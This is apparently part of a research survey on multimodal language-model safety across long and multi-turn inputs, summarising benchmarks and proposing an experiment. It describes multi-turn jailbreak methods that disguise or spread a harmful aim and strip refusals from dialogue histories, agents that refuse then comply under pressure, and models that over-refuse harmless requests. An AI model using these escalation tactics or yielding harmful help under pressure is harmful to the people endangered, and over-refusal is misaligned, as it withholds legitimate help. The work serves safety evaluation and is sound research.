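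Zhu and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in dialogues with pictures. They collected 2,000 harmful queries, each with an image, and had commercial models write dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns around each one. They then measured the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, in 17 models. These are the results for five of them:

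| Model | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 36% | 47% | 49% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 32% | 34% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 21% | 47% | 51% | 51% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 11% | 19% | 30% | 35% | 42% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41% | 42% | 54% | 51% | 54% |

All 17 models gave more harmful responses after eight turns than to a single prompt, and in each model most of the increase came by turn 4. Input length is a poor explanation for such an early rise because each input had only one image and at most 4,096 tokens. Many inputs in this field use more tokens than that for their first few images.

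The dialogues have more turns than the single prompts, but their writers also disguised the harmful aim or spread it over several questions. Zhu and colleagues edited dialogues that contained refusals, so the assistant in the history has cooperated so far. A model that imitates earlier replies would continue to cooperate. This fits the idea that earlier turns outweigh training, but the disguise alone could also explain the rise.

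The choice of queries may also exaggerate the increase. Zhu and colleagues drew some of them from a set that three open models had blocked as single prompts. This lowers the single-prompt rate, so some increase would follow even if dialogue had no effect.

Some responses count as harmful without involving anything dangerous. For medical, legal and financial questions, a response counts as unsafe if it doesn't warn the user that it is not professional advice. The harmful-response rate for financial advice was above 65% in every model.

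Reminders helped in most of the open models. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to read the dialogue, infer the user's intent, and add the relevant safety rules to the system prompt, the developer's part of the input. Harmful responses fell markedly except in the two LLaVA-NeXT models, which improved only after further training. The two Llama models began to refuse too often. But the added text also described the user's intent, so the gain may come more from detecting that intent than from repeating the rules.

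### Does the rate double because the conversation is longer?

Jindal and Deshpande (*REVEAL*, 2025) compared single requests with conversations of five to seven turns. They gave each of five models the same 950 conversations and counted harmful content that was sexual, violent or misleading.

| Model | Harmful responses to single requests | Conversations with a harmful turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.80% | 6.33% |
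| Pixtral 12B | 10.11% | 10.62% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 6.95% | 16.55% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.06% | 10.32% |
| Phi-3.5V | 3.98% | 13.18% |
| Average | 5.78% | 11.40% |

The average doubled, but three of the models account for nearly all of the increase. With 950 conversations, GPT-4o's rise of 1.5 points could be due to chance, and Pixtral hardly changed.

The scoring also favours a higher rate for conversations, because one harmful turn is enough to mark the whole conversation as harmful. If each of $n$ turns independently had a probability $p$ of a harmful response, the share of harmful conversations would be

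$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With six turns and $p = 0.0578$, the average for single requests, this gives 30%. The real figure is well below that, presumably because the conversations are designed to start with harmless topics and become more harmful. So the doubling could mean that safeguards weakened during the conversation, but it could also occur if they didn't. A fairer comparison would score the response to each conversation's final request with and without the earlier turns.

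Refusals give somewhat better evidence of a change. Phi-3.5V refused 57% of single requests but refused to engage in only 6% of conversations, even though a conversation offers more opportunities to refuse. The gradual build-up may also explain this, since a harmful request is harder to recognise when it seems to follow naturally from the last answer.

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating forgetting a harmful aim from failing to notice it. Its three-turn dialogues come in two versions. In the first, the conversation starts innocently and the harmful aim emerges at the end. In the second, the user states the harmful aim at the start, then asks questions that would be innocent on their own. A model that forgot the first turn should do badly on the second version.

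GPT-5-mini scored the responses from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a safe response that also recognised the risk. A separate multiple-choice test covered the user's intent, and random guessing would score 25% on average. The last column shows that test's results for the harmful dialogues in which the aim comes first.

| Model | Safety score, aim emerges last | Safety score, aim stated first | Recognises the stated aim |
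|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 3.40 | 4.50 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 96% |
| GPT 4.1 | 2.45 | 2.85 | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.57 | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 2.49 | 2.27 | 80% |
| Idefics3-8B | 2.37 | 1.61 | 54% |

Five of the seven commercial models did better when the user stated the harmful aim first, so forgetting over three turns is probably not their main problem. GPT 4.1 and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision usually identified the aim when asked about it but often gave the user unsafe answers, so they still had the information and didn't act on it. Idefics3-8B is more likely to have forgotten the aim, although it may never have understood the dialogue.

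A model can also get a safer score by refusing too much, so Liu and colleagues paired each harmful dialogue with a harmless one about the same scene. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.75 for helpfulness on the harmless dialogues that matched the aim-first version, while GPT 5.2 scored 4.15.

They also tested adding defensive text to the prompt. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one such text raised the safety score from 2.42 to 3.74 when the harmful aim emerged last, and from 2.87 to 4.05 when it came first. Helpfulness stayed about the same or improved slightly. But when the aim came first, the model's recognition of it fell from 76% to 54%. The text apparently made the model more careful without improving its understanding of the conversation.

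Some models stick to a refusal much more reliably than others. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested tool-using agents and measured how often they refused a dangerous request but later carried it out under continued pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did this after at most 10% of their refusals, Claude Haiku 4.5 after 47%, and Mistral Large 3 after 60%. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss this difference.

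To find out whether length matters, a tester would keep the final harmful request the same and vary what comes before it:

| Earlier turns | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions about unrelated pictures | Starting point | Effect of length |
| Turns that lead up to the request | Effect of the build-up | Both effects together |

*SafeMT*, *REVEAL* and *MTMCS-Bench* all use short dialogues, and most of their harmful dialogues build up to the request. None of them tests a long history of ordinary pictures, or whether a safety limit set at the start of a session still holds after dozens of images. The compaction tests by Chen and by Salle and colleagues cover forgotten limits, but only in text and code.

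### A confident wrong answer to a harmless request

In this invented example, a clinic uses a vision-language model to sort photographs of skin marks into "urgent" and "routine". Of 1,000 photographs, 50 show a mark that needs urgent attention. With no demonstrations, the model finds 45 of them and raises 95 false alarms.

The clinic then adds eight correctly labelled demonstrations, always ending with a routine case. Suppose the model now repeats that last label for a random 60% of the photographs and judges the other 40% as well as before.

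| Invented figures | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases found | 45 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Urgent cases missed | 5 | 32 |
| False alarms | 95 | 38 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 93% |

Accuracy rises even though the model misses more than six times as many urgent cases. Most photographs are routine, so repeating "routine" removes more false alarms than it adds missed cases. The clinic might well conclude from the higher accuracy that the demonstrations had helped.

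The copy rate wouldn't reveal the problem either. The model now answers "routine" for 944 photographs, a copy rate of 0.944, while a perfect model would have a rate of 0.95. Every answer is in the requested form, and a filter for harmful content would catch none of them.

A similar error could happen with several scans of one patient. If a doctor asks about the newest scan and the model describes last year's, the report may be fluent, medically sensible, and even correct for the older scan. Someone who reads the report without the scans is unlikely to notice the mistake.

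Demonstrations usually help large models, as they did Gemini 1.5 Pro in tests by Jiang and colleagues. The example shows what could happen if a clinic used a model that copies labels, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

The dialogue benchmarks would not detect such errors. Liu and colleagues left out healthcare and other high-stakes fields. *SafeMT* includes health questions, but a model could misread a photograph and still pass if it gave the required warning.

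The clinic could catch the error by counting missed urgent cases separately from false alarms. It could also run each photograph twice, once with a routine case as the last demonstration and once with an urgent one, to see whether the answer changes. This second check doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses. In the invented example, about 60% of the answers would change with the last label.

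## Does losing the instruction ever limit harm?

A model that loses instructions will also lose harmful instructions. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B gave malformed output for more than 90% of queries when enough demonstrations came before them. If those queries had asked for something dangerous, most of the output would probably have been useless. A test that counts only harmful answers would give this model a good safety score, even though no safeguard had worked.

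Losing the instruction almost certainly limits harm sometimes, since a model can't fulfil a request it hasn't understood. It is less clear how much of the safety that researchers measure comes from this, and whether that safety would remain if the model were fixed.

### Separating understanding from refusal

Let $U$ be the share of harmful requests that a model understands and pursues, in the sense that its output addresses the request, even if only to refuse it. Let $h$ be the share of those requests that it answers harmfully. If misunderstood requests never lead to harm, the harmful-response rate is

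$$H = U \times h.$$

A hypothetical model with $U = 0.50$ and $h = 0.60$ has a rate of harmful answers of 0.30. If a developer improves its instruction-following until $U = 0.95$ and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 0.57. The model still refuses the same share of the requests it understands, but it gives nearly twice as many harmful answers.

A model can also misunderstand a request and still say something harmful. If that happens for a share $m$ of the misunderstood requests, then

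$$H = U h + (1 - U)\,m.$$

Better understanding now raises $H$ only when $h$ is greater than $m$. With $m = 0.24$, the invented model's $H$ would rise from 0.42 to 0.58, a smaller increase from a worse starting point.

Few safety tests separately measure how often a model engages with a request and how harmful its engaged answers are. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, recommend reporting both separately. Across the four models they tested, prompts with images produced slightly less harm than text-only versions. Either the safeguards worked better on images or the models understood the images less well, and a single harm rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

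### Four kinds of safe response

*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often a response is safe because the model misunderstood. Its benchmark, MIR-SafetyBench, has 2,676 cases, each with two to four generated images. The harmful aim becomes clear only when the model relates the images to one another and to the text. The cases derive from 600 harmful questions about violence, self-harm, illegal activities, privacy, harassment and hate speech.

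They ran 19 models and used an automatic classifier to label each response harmful or safe. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then sorted the safe responses into four kinds:

| Kind of safe response | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Correct refusal | Refuses and explains why the request is harmful |
| Harmless misunderstanding | Misses the harmful aim and gives an irrelevant answer |
| Incomplete refusal | Refuses in a short, generic way without a reason |
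| Clever evasion | Recognises the harmful request but gives harmless, unhelpful content |

Harmless misunderstanding accounts for 46.51% of the safe responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5.97% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. LLaVA-1.5 responded safely in 53.51% of cases, so misunderstanding makes up about 25% of all its responses (0.4651 × 0.5351). Qwen2.5-VL-32B responded safely in only 14.39% of cases, so the share for that model is about 0.9%.

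The last two columns of this table show the same arithmetic for eight of the models. The final column estimates $h$ by dividing the harmful responses by all responses except harmless misunderstandings.

| Model | Harmful, of all responses | Misunderstanding, of safe responses | Misunderstanding, of all responses | Harmful, of requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.49% | 46.51% | 24.9% | 62% |
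| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 74.74% | 21.30% | 5.4% | 79% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 78.21% | 10.12% | 2.2% | 80% |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.43% | 12.88% | 2.4% | 83% |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | 85.31% | 6.36% | 0.9% | 86% |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.33% | 6.40% | 1.6% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 85.61% | 5.97% | 0.9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.25% | 0.57% | 0.5% | 15% |

(The two figures near 46.5% for LLaVA-1.5 are a coincidence.)

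LLaVA-1.5's harmful-response rate is 39 percentage points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-32B's, and misunderstanding requests explains only part of that gap. If LLaVA-1.5 understood as many requests as Qwen2.5-VL-32B and still answered 62% of them harmfully, its rate would rise by about 15 points. Even if it answered every misunderstood request harmfully, its rate would rise by less than 25 points.

Most of the remaining gap comes from clever evasion, which makes up about 27% of all responses from LLaVA-1.5 and 11% of those from the Qwen model. That label may overstate a weak model's ability, because generic text about a dangerous topic could come from a model that recognised the danger or from one that could do no better. If none of LLaVA-1.5's evasions came from recognising the danger, about half of its output would be safe only because the model lacked ability.

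By contrast, 87% of GPT-5.1's safe responses are correct refusals. Correct refusals make up 74% of all its responses, compared with about 1% of LLaVA-1.5's.

These results don't show that LLaVA-1.5 lost its instruction. The model takes one image at a time, so Chen and colleagues joined the pictures side by side, and the model may have been unable to make them out. The inputs are also short and contain no demonstrations.

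### Does better understanding bring more harm?

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger reasoning across images can come with more harmful responses. Their most useful evidence comes from two pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it with additional reasoning training. In the Kimi-VL pair, the reasoning version misunderstood fewer requests, and its rate of harmful responses was 3.5 points higher. The estimated $h$ hardly changed, so better understanding could account for most of the increase. In the other pair, Skywork-R1V3-38B's rate was 3.9 points higher than InternVL3-38B's, but the fall in misunderstanding can explain less than half of that increase.

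With 2,676 cases, both increases are larger than sampling error would usually produce. But they are small, and training a model to reason may change its refusals as well as its understanding.

Within the InternVL3 family, the pattern reverses at the largest size. The 78B model misunderstood less than the 38B model, and its rate of harmful responses was 7 points lower because it refused more often. Incomplete refusals made up 34% of its safe responses, against 10% for the 38B model. Among the commercial models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave harmful responses less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 39% against 50%. Chen and colleagues accept that the relationship does not hold for the most capable models. They argue that a model near the limit of its ability is most at risk, while a stronger one can solve the puzzle and still apply its safety rules. Better safety training by the companies would also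 explain these numbers.

Chen and colleagues kept a case only if it drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This may also affect the comparison by inflating the rates of harmful answers from related models such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

Another experiment makes it doubtful that complicated inputs generally limit harm. Chen and colleagues compared single-image and multi-image versions of 546 of the harmful questions. GPT-4o responded harmfully to 19% of the single-image versions and 65% of the multi-image ones. The rate rose from 27% to 58% even for Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which can take only one image and so received the images joined together. The multi-image versions had already passed the test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the single-image versions apparently had not, so the real differences are probably smaller.

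Chen and colleagues also looked inside four open models. They calculated attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread. For weights $p_k$ over the tokens in the input and the answer so far, it is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention. With several images, harmful responses had lower entropy on average than safe ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models concentrated on solving the puzzle and neglected safety.

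A simpler explanation is that low entropy may only be a sign that the model had found the relevant parts of the input. Of the safe responses from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the four models, only 0.7% were correct refusals, while 23% were misunderstandings and 72% were evasions. The analysis also left out answers under 1,000 characters, which would remove most short refusals. The comparison is therefore largely between answers that solved the puzzle and answers that did not.

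### Harm when the model does understand

Another way to remove the effect of misunderstanding is to test comprehension first. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, did this for 11 models that accept sound as well as text and images. They turned 972 harmful requests into 24 combinations of text, pictures, video and speech, for a total of 23,328 cases. For each case, a separate harmless question asked the model to describe what it perceived. Five language models compared the description with the original content, and only inputs that the tested model had understood counted towards its safety score:

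$$\text{conditional harm rate} = \frac{\text{understood inputs with a harmful answer}}{\text{understood inputs}}.$$

This is an estimate of $h$. A check against human labels for 500 responses found 94% agreement on whether the model had understood.

| Model | One medium | Two media | Three media |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
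| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Unified-IO2-xxlarge | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

The rate was higher with three media than with one in all 11 models, though it did not always rise with each added medium. This weakens the case for incidental protection, because the complexity that lowers $U$ can also raise $h$. If MiniCPM-o-2.6 understood every one-medium input, it would have to understand fewer than 29% of three-media inputs for its overall rate to fall below the original 17.6%.

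A model may describe an input correctly when asked to but lose the harmful request when it has to answer it. The conditional rate would count this as safety with understanding. It also leaves out any harm that results from misunderstanding.

### Misunderstandings that do harm

In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) measured that kind of harm. They gave five models the same questions in two forms. The text-only form named the dangerous object, while the other showed it in a picture and referred to it in the text as "this". Native speakers rated the responses from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 are unsafe, 3 is safe but useless, and 4 and 5 are safe and acceptable.

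Across the five models, about 11% of responses were unsafe both with text alone and with images. But the share of acceptable responses fell from about 67% with text alone to 48% with images, and the violation rate doesn't capture most of that drop. The images hardly changed the open models' violation rates, but many of their answers became short and unhelpful.

Failing to follow an instruction prevents harm only when the model should refuse it. One of the questions, for example, comes from a person who hints at suicide. Every open model responded appropriately when the text named the danger, but gave a bare non-answer when the danger appeared only in the picture. The scale counts that non-answer as safe, even though it gives a person in crisis no help.

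Noe and colleagues then examined all 38 responses in which the model had clearly misread the picture:

| Response after misreading the picture | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe but useless | 25 | 66% |
| Unsafe | 9 | 24% |
| Safe and useful | 4 | 11% |

In some of the unsafe cases, the model recommended something dangerous that the user hadn't asked about. In one of the useful cases, a model mistook a 10,000-yen note for a fictional larger one but still warned that counterfeiting is a crime.

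The 24% is more than twice the overall rate of unsafe responses. Misreading may not have caused the harm, because InternVL3 produced nearly half of the misreadings and gave unsafe responses 24% of the time anyway. But there is no sign in these numbers that misreading a picture made a model safer than usual.

The comparison between English and Japanese is less reliable, since one of the researchers rated the English responses alone. It shows answers getting worse in two different ways:

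| Model | Unsafe, English to Japanese | Acceptable, English to Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 18.5% → 7.5% | 46.2% → 5.0% |
| InternVL3 | 11.2% → 23.8% | 71.2% → 28.8% |

LLM-JP-4-VL became safer as measured by violation rate because its Japanese answers were extremely short, often just "no". InternVL3 became less useful and less safe.

### Safe answers with the wrong cause

A model that has understood part of the input can also give a safe response for the wrong reason. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,181 scenarios, each with an image and a question. Each model first answered normally, then reported which parts of the text and image affected safety. It also answered versions with the decisive detail changed, such as a picture with a dangerous object removed.

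Of 12,459 results, 29.8% had the right decision with incomplete or wrong evidence, and 9.8% had it with good evidence. About three-quarters of these correct decisions therefore lacked adequate support. Some of them were answers to harmless questions, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model was safe by accident. A model may also use evidence but report it badly, particularly when the report has to follow a fixed format.

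The altered versions, which remove the danger from the unsafe originals, test more directly whether the danger caused the caution. Claude Opus 4.6 warned or refused in 78% of the unsafe originals that had a harmless counterpart. In about a quarter of those cases, it also warned or refused on the harmless version, so something else in the input was probably enough to trigger the caution. The same check would work on a long input. If a model writes about the weather both with and without the harmful request, its output was not a response to the danger.

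Part of this caution depends on reading text in images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that, with a neutral question, models refused 61 to 100% of the time when images contained harmful text and 10 to 93% of the time when they were harmful photographs, depending on the model. A model that refuses because it reads a word in an image could stop refusing if it can no longer read that word, so poor understanding would remove a safeguard rather than act as one.

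*EviSafe* also gives mixed evidence on whether understanding raises harm. Across Qwen3-VL 4B, 8B and 235B, the score for identifying evidence rose from 60 to 63 to 72, and the share of unsafe requests answered without a warning or refusal rose from 32% to 34% to 39%. From InternVL3-8B to 14B, the evidence score rose from 53 to 56, but the share of unsafe requests answered this way fell from 63% to 60%.

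### How dependable is the protection?

Losing the instruction can incidentally prevent harm for a particular model and input. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets a row of repeated words is no closer to causing harm. Low ability may also make some harmful answers less useful. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a weaker model described an incomplete route to a harmful goal, while a stronger one gave a detailed procedure. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) allows for this by counting an attack as successful only if the model doesn't refuse, produces harmful content and completes the task.

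Current models are still weak enough for this to matter. *COHERENCE* (2026) tests how well a model matches text with the right images in a mixed document, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell by about 4.5 points with each additional image. Exact-match scoring may explain part of the drop, since it presumably requires more correct matches when there are more images.

Results on long text also hint at this effect. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on harmful aims that the models had to infer from the surrounding text. In the hardest version, the average share of safe outcomes fell from 52% without added text to 40% with 64,000 tokens of it. But it rose from 29% to 64% for Qwen3-next-80b-thinking and from 9% to 36% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test counts an incomplete answer as safe, so these two models may have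 lost track of the aim, or they may equally have recognised it more often. Models could generally work out harmless aims presented in the same way, so a lack of ability was not usually the problem.

The main weakness of this incidental protection is that the person asking usually controls the input. If a model loses a harmful request after 64 demonstrations, that person can send the request without them, leaving only the model's refusals as protection. The protection is somewhat stronger when the harmful instruction comes from someone else, such as the author of one page in a long document, who may not know how much other material the model will receive.

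Developers also can't count on demonstrations to confuse a model. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that all seven models tested, from Qwen3-VL-2B to GPT-5.4, gave harmful responses more often as the number of harmful demonstrations increased. In that test, at least, the models seem to have followed the pattern in the examples instead of losing it. Earlier dialogue turns can either increase or reduce harm. Harm rose over the turns in Zhu and colleagues' dialogues, but *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* found fewer harmful responses in conversations containing a meme than in single requests with one.

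Losing the instruction also makes the model fail on ordinary requests. Suppose the hypothetical model receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the repair has the same effect on both kinds. Raising the share of requests it understands from 50% to 95% adds 27 harmful answers, but it also lets the model understand 4,455 more ordinary requests. A severe enough harm could still outweigh that benefit, but then the 30 harmful answers the model gave before the repair would already have been unacceptable.

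### Would repairing instruction-following raise harm?

It could, if $h$ stays the same and is greater than $m$. The developer would have to reduce $h$ from 0.60 to about 0.32 to keep the invented model at its original rate of 0.30 with $U = 0.95$ and no harm from misunderstanding.

A reduction of that size looks feasible. Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o-2.6 on an existing set of safety examples with images. For requests that combined text with a picture of words, the share of understood inputs that got harmful answers fell from 62% to 14%. The model's score on a test of general ability fell from 44.8% to 43.7%. With $U = 0.95$ and $h = 0.14$, the invented model's rate would be 0.13, less than half its rate before the repair. MiniCPM-o-2.6 improved less on inputs that also included speech, where the share fell from 61% to 25%, so this safety training may not carry over fully to long inputs.

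No study seems to have tested the effect of such a repair on many-shot inputs with images. Rostami's transferable adapter offers a good way to do it, because its training uses only coloured shapes and arbitrary words. If harmful answers increased after adding it, the adapter could not have taught the model anything about the harmful subjects. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a model that loses harmless requests after many demonstrations, such as Qwen2-VL-2B, and a set of harmful requests from an existing benchmark.
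2. Write a harmless counterpart to each request with the same length, layout and difficulty. Success on these estimates $U$.
3. Put the same harmless demonstrations before both versions, since harmful demonstrations would raise $h$ by themselves.
4. Run every request with and without the adapter, at $K = 0$ and at a $K$ where the model usually fails.
5. Have people sort the outputs into harmful answers, refusals, safe answers and irrelevant text.

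The most informative cases are the harmful requests that the model answered with irrelevant text before the repair. If it now gives harmful answers to most of them, losing the instruction had been limiting harm. If it refuses most of them, the repair has restored its refusals as well as its ability to follow the instruction. The runs at $K = 0$ show whether the adapter changes refusals even without a long input.

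A hundred requests per condition would be enough to detect a rise from 0.30 to 0.57. Detecting a rise of 0.05 would take well over a thousand if each condition used different requests, and fewer if the tester used the same requests before and after the repair.
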